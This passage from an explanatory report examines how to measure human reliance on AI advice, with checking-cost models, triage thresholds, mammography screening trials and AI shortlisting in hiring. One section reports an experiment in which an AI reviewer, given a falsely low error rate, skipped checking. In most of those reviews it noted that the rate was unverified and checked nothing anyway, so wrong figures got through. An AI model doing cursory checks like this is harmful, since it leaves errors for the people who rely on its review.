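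Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice measures how much the AI influenced people, but not whether that influence was good. An assessor who moves three quarters of the way towards a terrible estimate still scores 0.75. Bo and colleagues therefore checked whether following the advice brought people closer to the true count. By that standard, wrong advice can still be worth following if the person's first guess was further from the true count.

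### Why the number of changed decisions is ambiguous

The share of all decisions that changed after people saw the AI's output is simple to report, and a vendor might present it as the tool's impact, but it counts changes for the worse along with changes for the better. In the example, Group A changes 200 decisions and Group B changes 160. The tool therefore appears to do more for Group A, even though a quarter of Group A's changes turn a right decision into a wrong one, compared with one in sixteen of Group B's.

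*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in X-ray reading between how often people changed their minds and how much they gained. The researchers recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers through an online survey. Each participant judged whether three arm or hand examinations, allocated from a set of 21, showed anything wrong. For each image, they gave a first answer and then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on. At the end of each examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The researchers deliberately used an AI that performed poorly on realistic cases, and it was right on 12 of the 21 examinations (57.1%).

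| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Said the heatmap changed their mind | 23.5% | 14.3% |
| Said the diagnosis changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy before any AI output | 49.9% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy after all AI output | 54.3% | 64.9% |
| Change in accuracy where the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy where the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

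The students reported changing their minds more often than the qualified radiographers but improved less. They also ended up below the 57.1% they would have reached by accepting every AI diagnosis, while the radiographers ended up above it. In a further 27.0% of the students' responses and 12.9% of the radiographers', participants reported that the diagnosis had made them reconsider without changing their minds. A count of changed decisions would miss this influence.

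There are three reasons to be cautious about the accuracy figures. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant. Participants gave their first answers about single images and their last ones after seeing the whole examination, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra images, as Rainey and colleagues acknowledge. Many participants also read the X-rays on a phone, which they would not do in a hospital.

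The changes in accuracy are also net figures. A fall of 9.6 points could mean that about ten answers in a hundred got worse and none got better, or that thirty got worse and twenty got better. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance depend on what happened in each case, so readers cannot calculate them from the study's published averages.

A low number of changes is just as hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers change ten decisions in 1,000. If they initially disagreed with the AI in 12 cases, the switch fraction is 83%. They usually follow the AI when they disagree with it, but they rarely disagree, so the tool is mostly redundant. If they initially disagreed in 240 cases, the switch fraction is 4%, and the reviewers either read the recommendations and rejected them or didn't read them. A log of what reviewers opened might help distinguish these explanations. Relative AI reliance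 would show how many useful corrections the reviewers passed up, whatever the reason.

### Changes in confidence and the reasons people give

The AI can also change people's confidence in a decision without changing the decision. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, measured both decisions and confidence among ten radiology residents, doctors training as specialists, with 3 to 12 months' experience in breast imaging. The residents rated 223 breasts from 112 mammography examinations on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a more suspicious image, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they rated the same examinations again, this time with access to the AI's output and their own earlier ratings.

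Residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of the 2,230 readings (9.7%), raising it in 125 and lowering it in 91. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, rising more often than it fell. The category, the confidence or both changed in 24.3%. In 14.6% of all readings only the confidence changed, so counting only new categories would have missed three in five of the readings that residents revised.

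A change in confidence can matter even if the decision stays the same, because a doctor who feels sure has less reason to ask for a second opinion. But changes in confidence are a poor guide to whether the decision improved. In some of the conditions Bo and colleagues tested, people's confidence rose more after wrongly following or rejecting the AI's advice than after choosing correctly.

Whenever residents changed a rating or their confidence, they had to choose a reason: the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, or "other/unclear". The first two reasons could produce identical entries in a table of changed ratings, but only the second means that the resident let the AI decide.

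Stated reasons are imperfect evidence. People don't always know why they changed their minds, and a trainee may prefer to say that she overlooked something than that she trusted the software. The list also had no separate option for a resident who changed her mind just from looking again. And because residents had to give reasons only for changes, the list could not capture cases where a resident doubted her first rating but kept it because the AI agreed.

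The residents' ratings moved closer to the experts'. Among the breasts that two experienced radiologists together rated as suspicious (category 4 or 5), the share that residents also rated 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The experts' ratings are not proof of cancer, since the study did not use biopsy results as its standard. The study also had no group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the 216 new ratings could have come from the second look alone. On the other hand, showing residents their earlier ratings probably discouraged changes. The 9.7% is therefore the share of ratings that changed after residents saw the AI's output, and the share that changed because of it could be higher or lower.

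### Which measures researchers use

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. The table shows how many experiments used each measure and what information it requires.

| Measure | Experiments (of 22) | Needs an initial decision? | Needs the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 | No | Yes |
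| Over-reliance | 13 | Depends on the definition | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement fraction | 8 | No | No |
| Switch fraction | 8 | Yes | No |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Depends on the definition | Yes |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of advice | 1 | Yes | No |

The count for the switch fraction is 8 in the review's text and 7 in its summary table. More importantly, Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because those measures cannot show whether reliance was appropriate. The table therefore probably understates how common these measures are in research on AI advice overall.

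Researchers use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" for different calculations. One formula in the review divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives Group A an over-reliance of 50 ÷ 240, or 21%. The review also describes an older approach that counts every wrong recommendation a person ends up following, including those that matched the person's own initial mistake. As a share of the AI's errors, that gives 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. Comparing over-reliance across studies therefore requires checking the denominator first. The formula for the weight of advice also needs checking, because the review's appendix prints it upside down, which would mean dividing by zero for a person who ignored the advice.

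Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded an initial decision in at least part of the study. Without one, a researcher can see that the final decision matches the AI's but not whether the person changed their answer. Bo and colleagues asked people to answer first partly because they wanted participants to engage with the question, and because they suspected that showing the advice immediately would make over-reliance artificially high. If they are right, asking for an initial decision also changes how people work.

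Few workplaces collect this information. The court clerk sees the tool's recommendation from the start, so the court could calculate an agreement fraction but not a switch fraction or either reliance rate. If someone later determined the right answers for a sample of files, the court could also calculate accuracy and the catch rate. It would then know how many errors got through, but not whether the clerk would have avoided them on her own.

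We also can't learn much from the experiments about what scores to expect from professionals. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do short online tasks), and seven used a simulated AI. In most, participants chose between fixed options with a known correct answer.

Much of what people now ask of AI is harder to count this way. A language model may draft a letter, argue for two options at once, or recommend something for reasons that the user accepts while rejecting the conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement and switch fractions fit such output poorly, because a person can rely on one sentence and discard the next. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's wording survives into the final text, or tracking adoption turn by turn through a conversation. A reviewer could also record a separate decision on each factual claim, much as the court's tool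 treats each legal requirement separately. But surviving text, like the agreement fraction, doesn't show whether the user checked what the AI wrote. And a long conversation may have no initial decision to record, if the user began to form a view while already talking to the AI.

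## Why can a reviewer who checks less look more efficient?

Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask the same AI model to draft a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. The careful analyst compares the draft with the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The quick analyst reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six. A firm that tracks only hours would rate her as more than five times as fast, but she saved the extra 28 minutes by not checking the figures, so both errors remain in her brief.

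The 28 minutes the quick analyst saved may be lost later. If a client acts on the wrong figures, somebody will have to sort out the consequences, and it may not be her. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses "verification debt" to mean checks that are still outstanding when people start to rely on an AI's output, and points out that unchecked work isn't necessarily wrong. If the draft had been correct, she would have saved the time and nothing would have needed fixing later.

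### Pricing an error in minutes

Lijo argues that a claim about saved time needs two numbers:

time saved = 1 − (mean time with AI ÷ mean time without it)

excess escaped errors = share of finished work with an error when people use AI − the same share when they don't

The first measure is based on the ratio of mean times, which Lijo prefers to other averages. For the second, an auditor checks finished work, both aided and unaided, without knowing which is which. The second measure can be negative because unaided people also make mistakes.

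If a tool saves time and lets through no extra errors, there is nothing to weigh up. If it saves time but lets through more errors, the answer depends on what an error costs. That varies too much for Lijo to choose a figure, so he calculates the cost at which the tool stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ excess escaped errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but adds three faulty pieces of work per hundred, it saves time overall as long as each added faulty piece takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix.

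Whether the quick analyst saves time overall depends on the comparison. She saves 84 minutes compared with working by hand but adds one faulty brief, assuming the handmade one would have been right. She therefore breaks even if the faulty brief loses the firm 84 minutes. Compared with her careful colleague, she breaks even at only 28 minutes. If a faulty brief loses the firm an hour, her way of using AI is better than working by hand but worse than her colleague's.

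Lijo also applies the formula to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 0.245 drop in the share of right answers gives a break-even time of about 47 minutes. GPT-4 was therefore worth using on this task only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, which is a little longer than the whole task took without AI.

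### How much checking pays

To work out how long a reviewer should check, Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of search that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s. The application to AI comes from an unreviewed preprint by this one author, who has not tested it on people. It uses five quantities:

- q is the AI's error rate, the chance that a draft contains an error.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
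- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once she has found it.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend them.

If a draft contains an error, the chance that she finds it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

This is her catch rate. If κ is 5, she finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so she finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

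Her expected cost per draft, leaving out the time for writing the prompt and waiting, is

V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

When she starts checking, she finds errors at a rate of q/κ per minute, and each one she finds saves c − R minutes. A minute of checking therefore saves q(c − R)/κ minutes at first. If that is less than one, she shouldn't check at all. The error rate at which it equals one is

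q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Suppose κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600. Then q† is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If the AI's error rate is 10%, checking at first saves 11.8 minutes for every minute spent. This return shrinks by the factor e^(−V/κ) as she goes on, and she should stop when it has fallen to one. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ × ln(q/q†) = 5 × ln(11.8) = 12.3 minutes

At that point the chance that the draft still contains an error is q × e^(−V/κ), which equals q†, or 0.85%, and doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. With an AI that errs in 5% of drafts, the reviewer would check for 8.9 minutes and still let through errors in 0.85% of drafts. In this model, a more accurate AI saves checking time but doesn't reduce escaped errors until its error rate falls below q†.

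All this assumes the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate. A reviewer who believes it is 1% when it is 10% puts the wrong number into the formula and checks for less than a minute.

| Average per draft (rounded) | Believes 10%, correctly | Believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Repair | 0.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Time on the clock | 13.3 minutes | 1.0 minute |
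| Catch rate | 92% | 15% |
| Escaped errors | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
| Total cost | 18.3 minutes | 51.8 minutes |

The trusting reviewer looks about 12 minutes faster on every draft but takes 33.5 minutes more in total. Lijo shows that the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates the error rate, provided she still does some checking. Overestimating the error rate does less harm, with a tenfold overestimate losing only about 7 minutes per draft, because time wasted on extra checking adds up more slowly than losses from escaped errors.

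The formulas also show why a fall in checking time is so hard to interpret. Suppose checking falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At least three changes could have caused this:

| What changed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|
| Better links to the evidence halved κ to 2.5 minutes | 0.42% |
| The AI's error rate fell to 4.1%, and the reviewer knows it | 0.85% |
| The AI's error rate is still 10%, but the reviewer believes it is 4.1% | 2.1% |

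The logged time would be 7.9 minutes in each case, although escaped errors halve in the first and more than double in the last.

### How far the model can be trusted

The exact figures depend on strong assumptions, including that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that every repair works. The reviewer is also assumed to decide in advance how long to check, to keep checking even after she finds an error, and to give an error's later consequences the same weight as her own time.

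Lijo reran the calculations with some of these assumptions changed. With detection curves of a different shape, the logarithmic rule for checking time failed and the share of escaped errors was no longer constant. When the reviewer stopped at the first error she found, escaped errors rose slightly as the AI improved, from 0.60% with an AI that errs in 30% of drafts to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would add repair time.

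A reviewer who underestimates the error rate never spends longer on a draft than a calibrated reviewer, and she lets through at least as many errors. This holds for any detection curve, as long as the other assumptions hold.

Lijo tested two of the predictions in an experiment that used AI models instead of people as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs containing nine figures each, like those in his lookup experiment. Its instructions set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if the error rate was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%.

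When Lijo told the AI reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually, as the formula predicts. In 96% of these reviews, it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in three quarters of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked all nine.

He then gave the AI reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. It looked up about 7 fewer of the 9 figures on average, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Using the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

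The AI reviewer followed a sensible rule that produced bad work because the error rate was false. If the error rate had been 3%, skipping the check would have added 18 minutes of work on average (3% of 600), less than the 27 minutes for a full check. But the result partly reflects how well one AI model did the arithmetic in its instructions. Lijo says it isn't direct evidence about people, who are rarely told the penalty for each mistake in advance.

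### Do people respond to costs and stakes?

Some evidence suggests that people weigh effort against stakes in a similar way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 crowd workers. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The main outcome was how often they accepted a wrong suggestion.

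The effort of checking affected how often participants accepted wrong answers. When they saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones, which took less effort to solve. Highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, because participants could see whether it crossed a wall, but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were much harder to follow, and people who got them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried that version.

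In another study, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. In Lijo's terms, better explanations lower κ, and a higher bonus raises the part of c that the reviewer bears. Both changes lower q†, so both should make her check more carefully.

However, explanations were unusually helpful in the mazes. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route it displayed went through a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the mistake. A language model, by contrast, can give a fluent and plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

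### When somebody else pays for the error

In an office, the person who skips a check often isn't the one who deals with the error. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who knows that the AI errs in 10% of drafts, would bear only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to an error. Her personal threshold for checking is then 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%, so checking is no longer worth her time. The expected time lost by everyone combined rises from 18.3 minutes per draft to 60, even though she has judged the AI's error rate correctly.

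*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more generally. A worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how hard to check if she delegates. She weighs success against her own effort. Her institution usually has more to lose from a failure and bears only part of her effort. Her best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check.

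In a version of the paper's main example, a sensible worker can make her institution worse off. She succeeds 75% of the time by hand, while the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, which also bears 30% of the burden of her effort. Suppose that working by hand takes 2 units of effort and that she is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. If she delegates to the AI, she loses 1.4 units (10% of 14) through extra failures but saves 2 units of effort, so she is 0.6 units better off. The institution loses 2.6 units through the extra failures and gets back only 0.6 from her saved effort, so it is 2 units worse off.

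A better AI can lower a worker's success rate. If the AI succeeded only 60% of the time, delegating would lead to a loss of 2.1 units from extra failures for the same worker, so she would do the task by hand and succeed 75% of the time. When the AI improves to 65%, she delegates, and her success rate falls to 65%. Overestimating the AI has a similar effect, because workers then delegate before it is good enough. Workers who are good at finding AI errors can benefit from the same tool, so an average over all staff may hide other workers' lower success rates.

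The switches are also abrupt because the basic model assumes, for simplicity, that the value of delegating rises in a straight line with the amount delegated. Near a threshold, a small difference in a worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can change her choice from working by hand to delegating everything. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows more steeply as workers delegate more, workers delegate some of their tasks and the change is smoother.

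Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without AI. With AI, the average time per case fell by about a third. The share of cases in which the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions also fell, from 44.7% to 39.5%, a difference of only two cases. This looks like the predicted trade of accuracy for time, but Huang and colleagues say the exercise does not validate the model.

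### Less effort without more trust

An experiment on fact-checking suggests that less checking doesn't always mean more trust in the AI, so we can't use effort even as a rough measure of reliance.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true. Participants could also look things up online, and they earned more for accurate answers.

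Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. Some of that difference could be because statements the AI rates with high confidence are also easier for people to judge. A second stage is more informative because new participants judged some statements with the AI's assessment and others without it.

| | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
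|---|---|---|
| Reported using outside sources | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| Clicked the search link | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Time per statement | 48.3 seconds | 44.6 seconds |
| Correct answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |

Effort fell by roughly a tenth and accuracy rose. Time fell most, by about 7 seconds, when the AI rated a statement more than 75% likely to be true, and by only about 1 second when the rating was between 25% and 75%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort did little harm to what people found out for themselves, except on statements the AI rated as probably false. On those, answers based on people's own information would have been right about 2.7 percentage points less often.

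But participants also made too little use of the AI. In the first stage, when its assessment was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They checked less when the AI was confident but still overrode it too often. Agarwal and colleagues trace most of this to overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true and 29% of those they called definitely false. The overconfidence was worst among those who had not used outside sources. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting participants' neglect of the AI's assessment.

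A reviewer who stops checking may accept the AI's answer or follow her own hunch. The participants were lay people judging trivia. Agarwal and colleagues note that an earlier study found the opposite problem among radiologists, who judged their own knowledge well but gave the AI too little weight.

### When checking less is the right choice

The quick analyst may be right to skip checks when the AI rarely makes mistakes. With the figures in Lijo's model, a reviewer of an AI that errs in 0.5% of drafts should not check at all, because even the first minute of checking wouldn't be worth the time. Human review can also make results worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if their participants saw its assessments and made every decision, accuracy would be about 83.0%. The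 best division of decisions between people and the AI would leave 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%, hardly better than the AI alone. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's assessments as others did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

To justify skipping the check, an organisation needs to know the AI's error rate on its own kind of work, which it can learn only by checking. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k drafts in a row contain no errors is (1 − q)^k. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than q†, (1 − q†)^k has to be below 5%, which takes about 3 ÷ q† error-free drafts in a row. In Lijo's example, that means thoroughly checking 352 drafts and finding no errors.

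The organisation needs more clean drafts when an escaped error does more damage. If an escaped error lost it 6,000 minutes instead of 600, q† would fall to 0.08% and it would need about 3,600 clean drafts. For the financial briefs in his experiment, where the threshold was 4.5%, about 67 were enough. The AI model that drafted them made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so the review could have been dropped at that threshold.

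The audits have to catch errors reliably, because an auditor who misses half the errors could approve an AI with twice the acceptable error rate. An absence of complaints is even weaker evidence, because people complain only about errors they notice. The acceptable error rate must also account for harm to clients, debtors or patients, or it will be set too high.

A low average error rate can also hide a group of cases that still need checking. Suppose 5% of files are handwritten and the rest are typed, and an AI makes errors in 8% of the handwritten files and 0.1% of the typed ones. Its overall error rate is about 0.5%, below the 0.85% threshold. A reviewer who relied on that average would check nothing, but she should spend about 11 minutes on each handwritten file and skip the typed ones.

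## How can decisions pass to the AI while a person still signs them?

If an office sorts its files first, has a reviewer check only the handwritten ones, and passes the typed ones unread, the AI alone decides the typed ones. Decisions can therefore pass to the AI because of how the office arranges the work, even if reviewers are always attentive. The AI may choose which cases a reviewer sees, rank them, or propose the options she picks from. A quota can also leave her too little time to disagree.

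### The arithmetic of triage

Suppose a case takes 10 minutes without AI. The office then adopts a triage tool, and 60% of cases go through unread. The other 40% now take 12 minutes each, because the easy cases have gone. The mean time per case is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 minutes, a fall of 52%. Each case that somebody reads takes 20% longer, but a manager who sees only the mean might conclude that staff work twice as fast.

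If u is the share of cases that go unread, and r is the time per read case divided by the old time per case, then

fall in mean time = 1 − (1 − u) × r

In the example this is 1 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.52. The share of cases that staff no longer have to read, u, is by definition also the share of decisions that the AI makes alone, so better training or clearer explanations cannot make the two differ.

Checking a random sample of the unread cases reduces the transfer only slightly. If staff read one in twenty of them, at 12 minutes each, the saving drops from 52% to about 48%, and the AI still decides 57% of all cases alone. The sample is still useful because it lets the office estimate how often the AI is wrong about cases nobody reads.

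### The threshold sets the saving

A triage tool usually gives each case a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which a case skips review. Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, set out what follows from that choice. Their system uses AI to extract facts about batteries, such as their chemistry, from published documents. It accepts a value automatically if the AI's confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Then

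remaining errors = error rate among accepted values × share accepted

and human effort is proportional to 1 − share accepted. As with Ahuja's review burden, these figures are optimistic if reviewers miss errors or if the values they review are harder than average.

Suppose a tool accepts 60% of cases, people check the rest, and the tool is wrong about 0.5% of the cases it accepts. Errors then remain in 0.3% of all cases. If somebody lowers the threshold so that the same tool accepts 80% of cases and is wrong about 1.5% of them, errors remain in 1.2% of all cases. The change halves human effort and quadruples errors. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many errors a saved hour is worth, and if an office keeps the vendor's default, the vendor has made that decision.

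Zhu and colleagues set a stricter threshold for facts that identify a battery than for minor descriptive ones. Their reviewer has to tick an attestation before exporting the data, and that one tick can cover both the values she examined and those the system accepted for her.

General accuracy figures don't determine where the threshold should be. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* about the area under the curve, a common summary of a test's accuracy. This measure averages performance over every possible threshold, so two systems can have the same area under the curve and behave very differently at the threshold a screening programme uses.

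### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The best evidence on triage comes from breast screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, examinations that an AI scored as low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those it scored as high risk went to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University, where many of the researchers work.

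The trial randomly assigned women to this scheme or to standard double reading, and its full analysis covered 105,934 of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's three published analyses, the last of which is *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
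|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. Interval cancers come to light between screening rounds, so they include cancers that the radiologists missed. The ratio of interval cancers in the AI group to those in the comparison group was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). By the trial's standard, the AI scheme was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the trial did not establish that it reduced interval cancers. None of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

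The 44% fall in reading work implies that about 88% of women had a single reader, because dropping one of two readings saves only half the work on an examination. This estimate leaves aside any extra readings to settle disagreements. The AI determined whether a second radiologist looked, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists still decided whom to call back for further tests.

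MASAI openly moved part of the decision to the AI and compared the results with the old arrangement. Women in the AI group seem to have been served at least as well. We cannot tell from the trial how much of the gain came from triage, because the marks on the images may have contributed more to finding the extra cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian guideline panel now suggests AI triage to one or two readers for women at average risk.

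Other trials leave more doubt about the size of the benefit. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled three randomised or paired trials of AI-supported screening and got a detection ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55). They got a more precise ratio of 1.22 (1.08 to 1.37) from five non-randomised studies, but warn that confounding, meaning other differences between the groups, would produce this pattern.

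### PRAIM: scans tagged as normal

One of the five was PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It compared examinations for which at least one of the two radiologists used an AI-supported viewer with examinations for which neither did. The AI tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal". If a radiologist read one of the most suspicious scans and saw nothing wrong, a "safety net" alert showed her where to look again.

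Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds over one with no tag, and 99 seconds over one in the safety net. Scans the AI considers normal are probably easier to read anyway, so the 14-second gap between the first two may not all be time saved by the tag. The researchers could measure times only in the AI viewer, which leaves no unaided time for comparison. Without it, nobody can calculate a verification effort ratio from these data or tell how much less closely the radiologists looked.

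The radiologists did not always accept the tags. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged examinations (5.2%) to a conference of radiologists, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. In the control group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer, they sent almost the same share to a conference (5.1%). They found cancer at a higher rate, with 25 cases among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal. The cancer counts are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, so the difference is weak evidence that the tag caused radiologists to miss cancers.

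Radiologists made their own judgment before the safety net alerted them, which makes its influence easier to see. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, a switch fraction of 48% for this one kind of disagreement. Those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only follow-up will make it clearer whether the rejected alerts were false alarms or missed cancers.

Triage can also affect work that it was not meant to affect. In this study, radiologists chose their software for each examination and could see the normal tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read all the tagged scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest because it had better zoom functions and conferences were easier when everyone had used the same viewer. As a result, 59.4% of the AI group's examinations had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

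Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis because of this. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After adjustment for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the scans, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of the estimated gain therefore depends on the adjustment. Several checks supported the adjustment, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where there should have been none, but it can't replace random assignment. Some authors also work for Vara, which makes the AI.

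Finally, they simulated a programme in which nobody reads the tagged scans. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15.0% lower. In the AI group's raw counts, this programme would have missed 20 of 1,679 cancers, or about one for every 7,700 unread examinations. It would also have spared 1,885 women a recall that found no cancer. However, the simulation could not count cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and it assumed that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before.

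The simulated workload saving was 56.7%, which is the share of scans tagged normal. The developers had set the threshold in advance to tag about 60% of scans as normal. A programme that wanted a saving of 40% or 70% could have chosen another threshold, which would also have changed the number of missed cancers.

The 56.7% is also a share of examinations, not of reading time. Tagged scans took 39 seconds on average (a few took very long, which pulled the mean well above the median), and the others took 67 seconds. In the AI group, leaving the tagged scans unread would hand the AI the decision on 59% of examinations but save only about 46% of reading time.

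### Ranking and shortlisting

A ranking becomes a form of triage as soon as somebody stops reading partway down the list. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list. The municipality could fit it into its hiring process in three ways:

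| Use of the tool | Who scores the applicants | Who chooses the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The recruiter and the hiring manager, separately | The two of them, in a meeting |
| Scoring | Mostly the AI | The two of them, working from the AI's ranking |
| Shortlisting | Mostly the AI | The ranking and a cut-off |

In every version, the tool first removes applicants who lack a mandatory qualification. People handle later stages, such as the competence interview and the final choice.

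Suppose 200 qualified people apply and 20 reach the interview. If the tool draws up the shortlist, it rejects 180 people whose applications no one at the municipality has seen. The hiring manager may then interview the other 20 carefully, choose among them and sign the appointment, but she cannot reconsider anyone else. Brännström and colleagues list questions that people in each role need to be able to answer, and one of the hiring manager's is whether she can take responsibility for the decision given how it was reached. They conclude that she cannot answer it for the rejected applicants.

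The middle option is harder to assess. The recruiter and manager still meet, but neither has scored the applicants, so they arrive without views of their own. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, but overriding it means going through each applicant's detailed scores. Brännström and colleagues expect this to favour the AI's order. They did their analysis before anybody had used the tool, so it shows who would have a chance to consider an applicant, but not how often people would follow the ranking.

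They also found that an employer could mistake a person's assessment for the AI's. The company sends some applicants' answers to outside human scorers, but the recruiter's screen doesn't show which.

An office can also create a cut-off without choosing one. If an AI ranks 100 complaints by urgency and staff have time for 40, the other 60 wait or lapse. The cut-off then depends on both the ranking and the available staff time, so it will move in a busier week.

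### Choosing among the AI's proposals

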